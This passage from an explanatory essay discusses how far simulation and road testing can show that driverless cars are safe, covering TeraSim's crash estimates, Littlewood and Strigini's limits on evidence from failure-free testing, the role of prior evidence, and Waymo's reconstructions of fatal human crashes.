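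The estimate is only as accurate as the model of normal traffic used to compute the weights. If drivers actually cut in once every 30,000 miles, the estimated crash rate in the example is more than three times too low, and staging more cut-ins would not correct it.

Later simulators try to reproduce more of the natural variety of traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 simulated episodes with the planning software from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. It estimated 4,160 crashes per million miles, or one every 240 miles, which is more than 2,000 times its estimate for human drivers. Because crashes were so frequent, the experiment provides little evidence of how well the simulator would estimate the crash rate of a car that crashes as rarely as people do. The software also received the true position of every object, so the estimate excludes crashes that start with the car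 failing to detect something.

### What testing can't establish

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, had already set out a general limit on evidence from testing. They were concerned with software such as aircraft flight controls, where the target can be one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Suppose an analyst starts with no preference among possible failure rates and sees t hours of operation without a failure. The chance of another s hours without one is then

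t/(t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about one chance in a million of lasting a billion. The analyst would need to observe a billion failure-free hours to give it an even chance of lasting another billion. A thousand copies running continuously would take 114 years to accumulate that many hours.

Other evidence can help, such as the record of similar systems, an analysis of the design or a mathematical proof that part of the program is correct. In the simplest case, this evidence acts like b extra hours without a failure, and the chance becomes

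(b + t)/(b + t + s)

If the developer can test for only 10,000 hours, b must be almost a billion for the system to have even odds of lasting a billion hours. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior evidence. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify such a strong prior.

The target for cars is far less extreme, so reasonable prior evidence can make a practical difference. Suppose a new version of a car causes either 0.2 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles. An analyst who starts with even odds needs 164 million miles without a death to lower the probability of the higher rate to 5%. An analyst who starts by giving the higher rate a 10% probability needs only 42 million. But if that starting probability should have been 30%, the analyst needed 117 million miles and will have stopped much too early.

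The starting figure therefore needs separate evidence. One source would be the share of earlier versions that passed the same simulated tests and then did badly on the road. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the car avoids the kinds of deaths that people cause, but much weaker evidence about mistakes that a human driver would be unlikely to make. In 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and a set of reconstructed human crashes might contain nothing similar.
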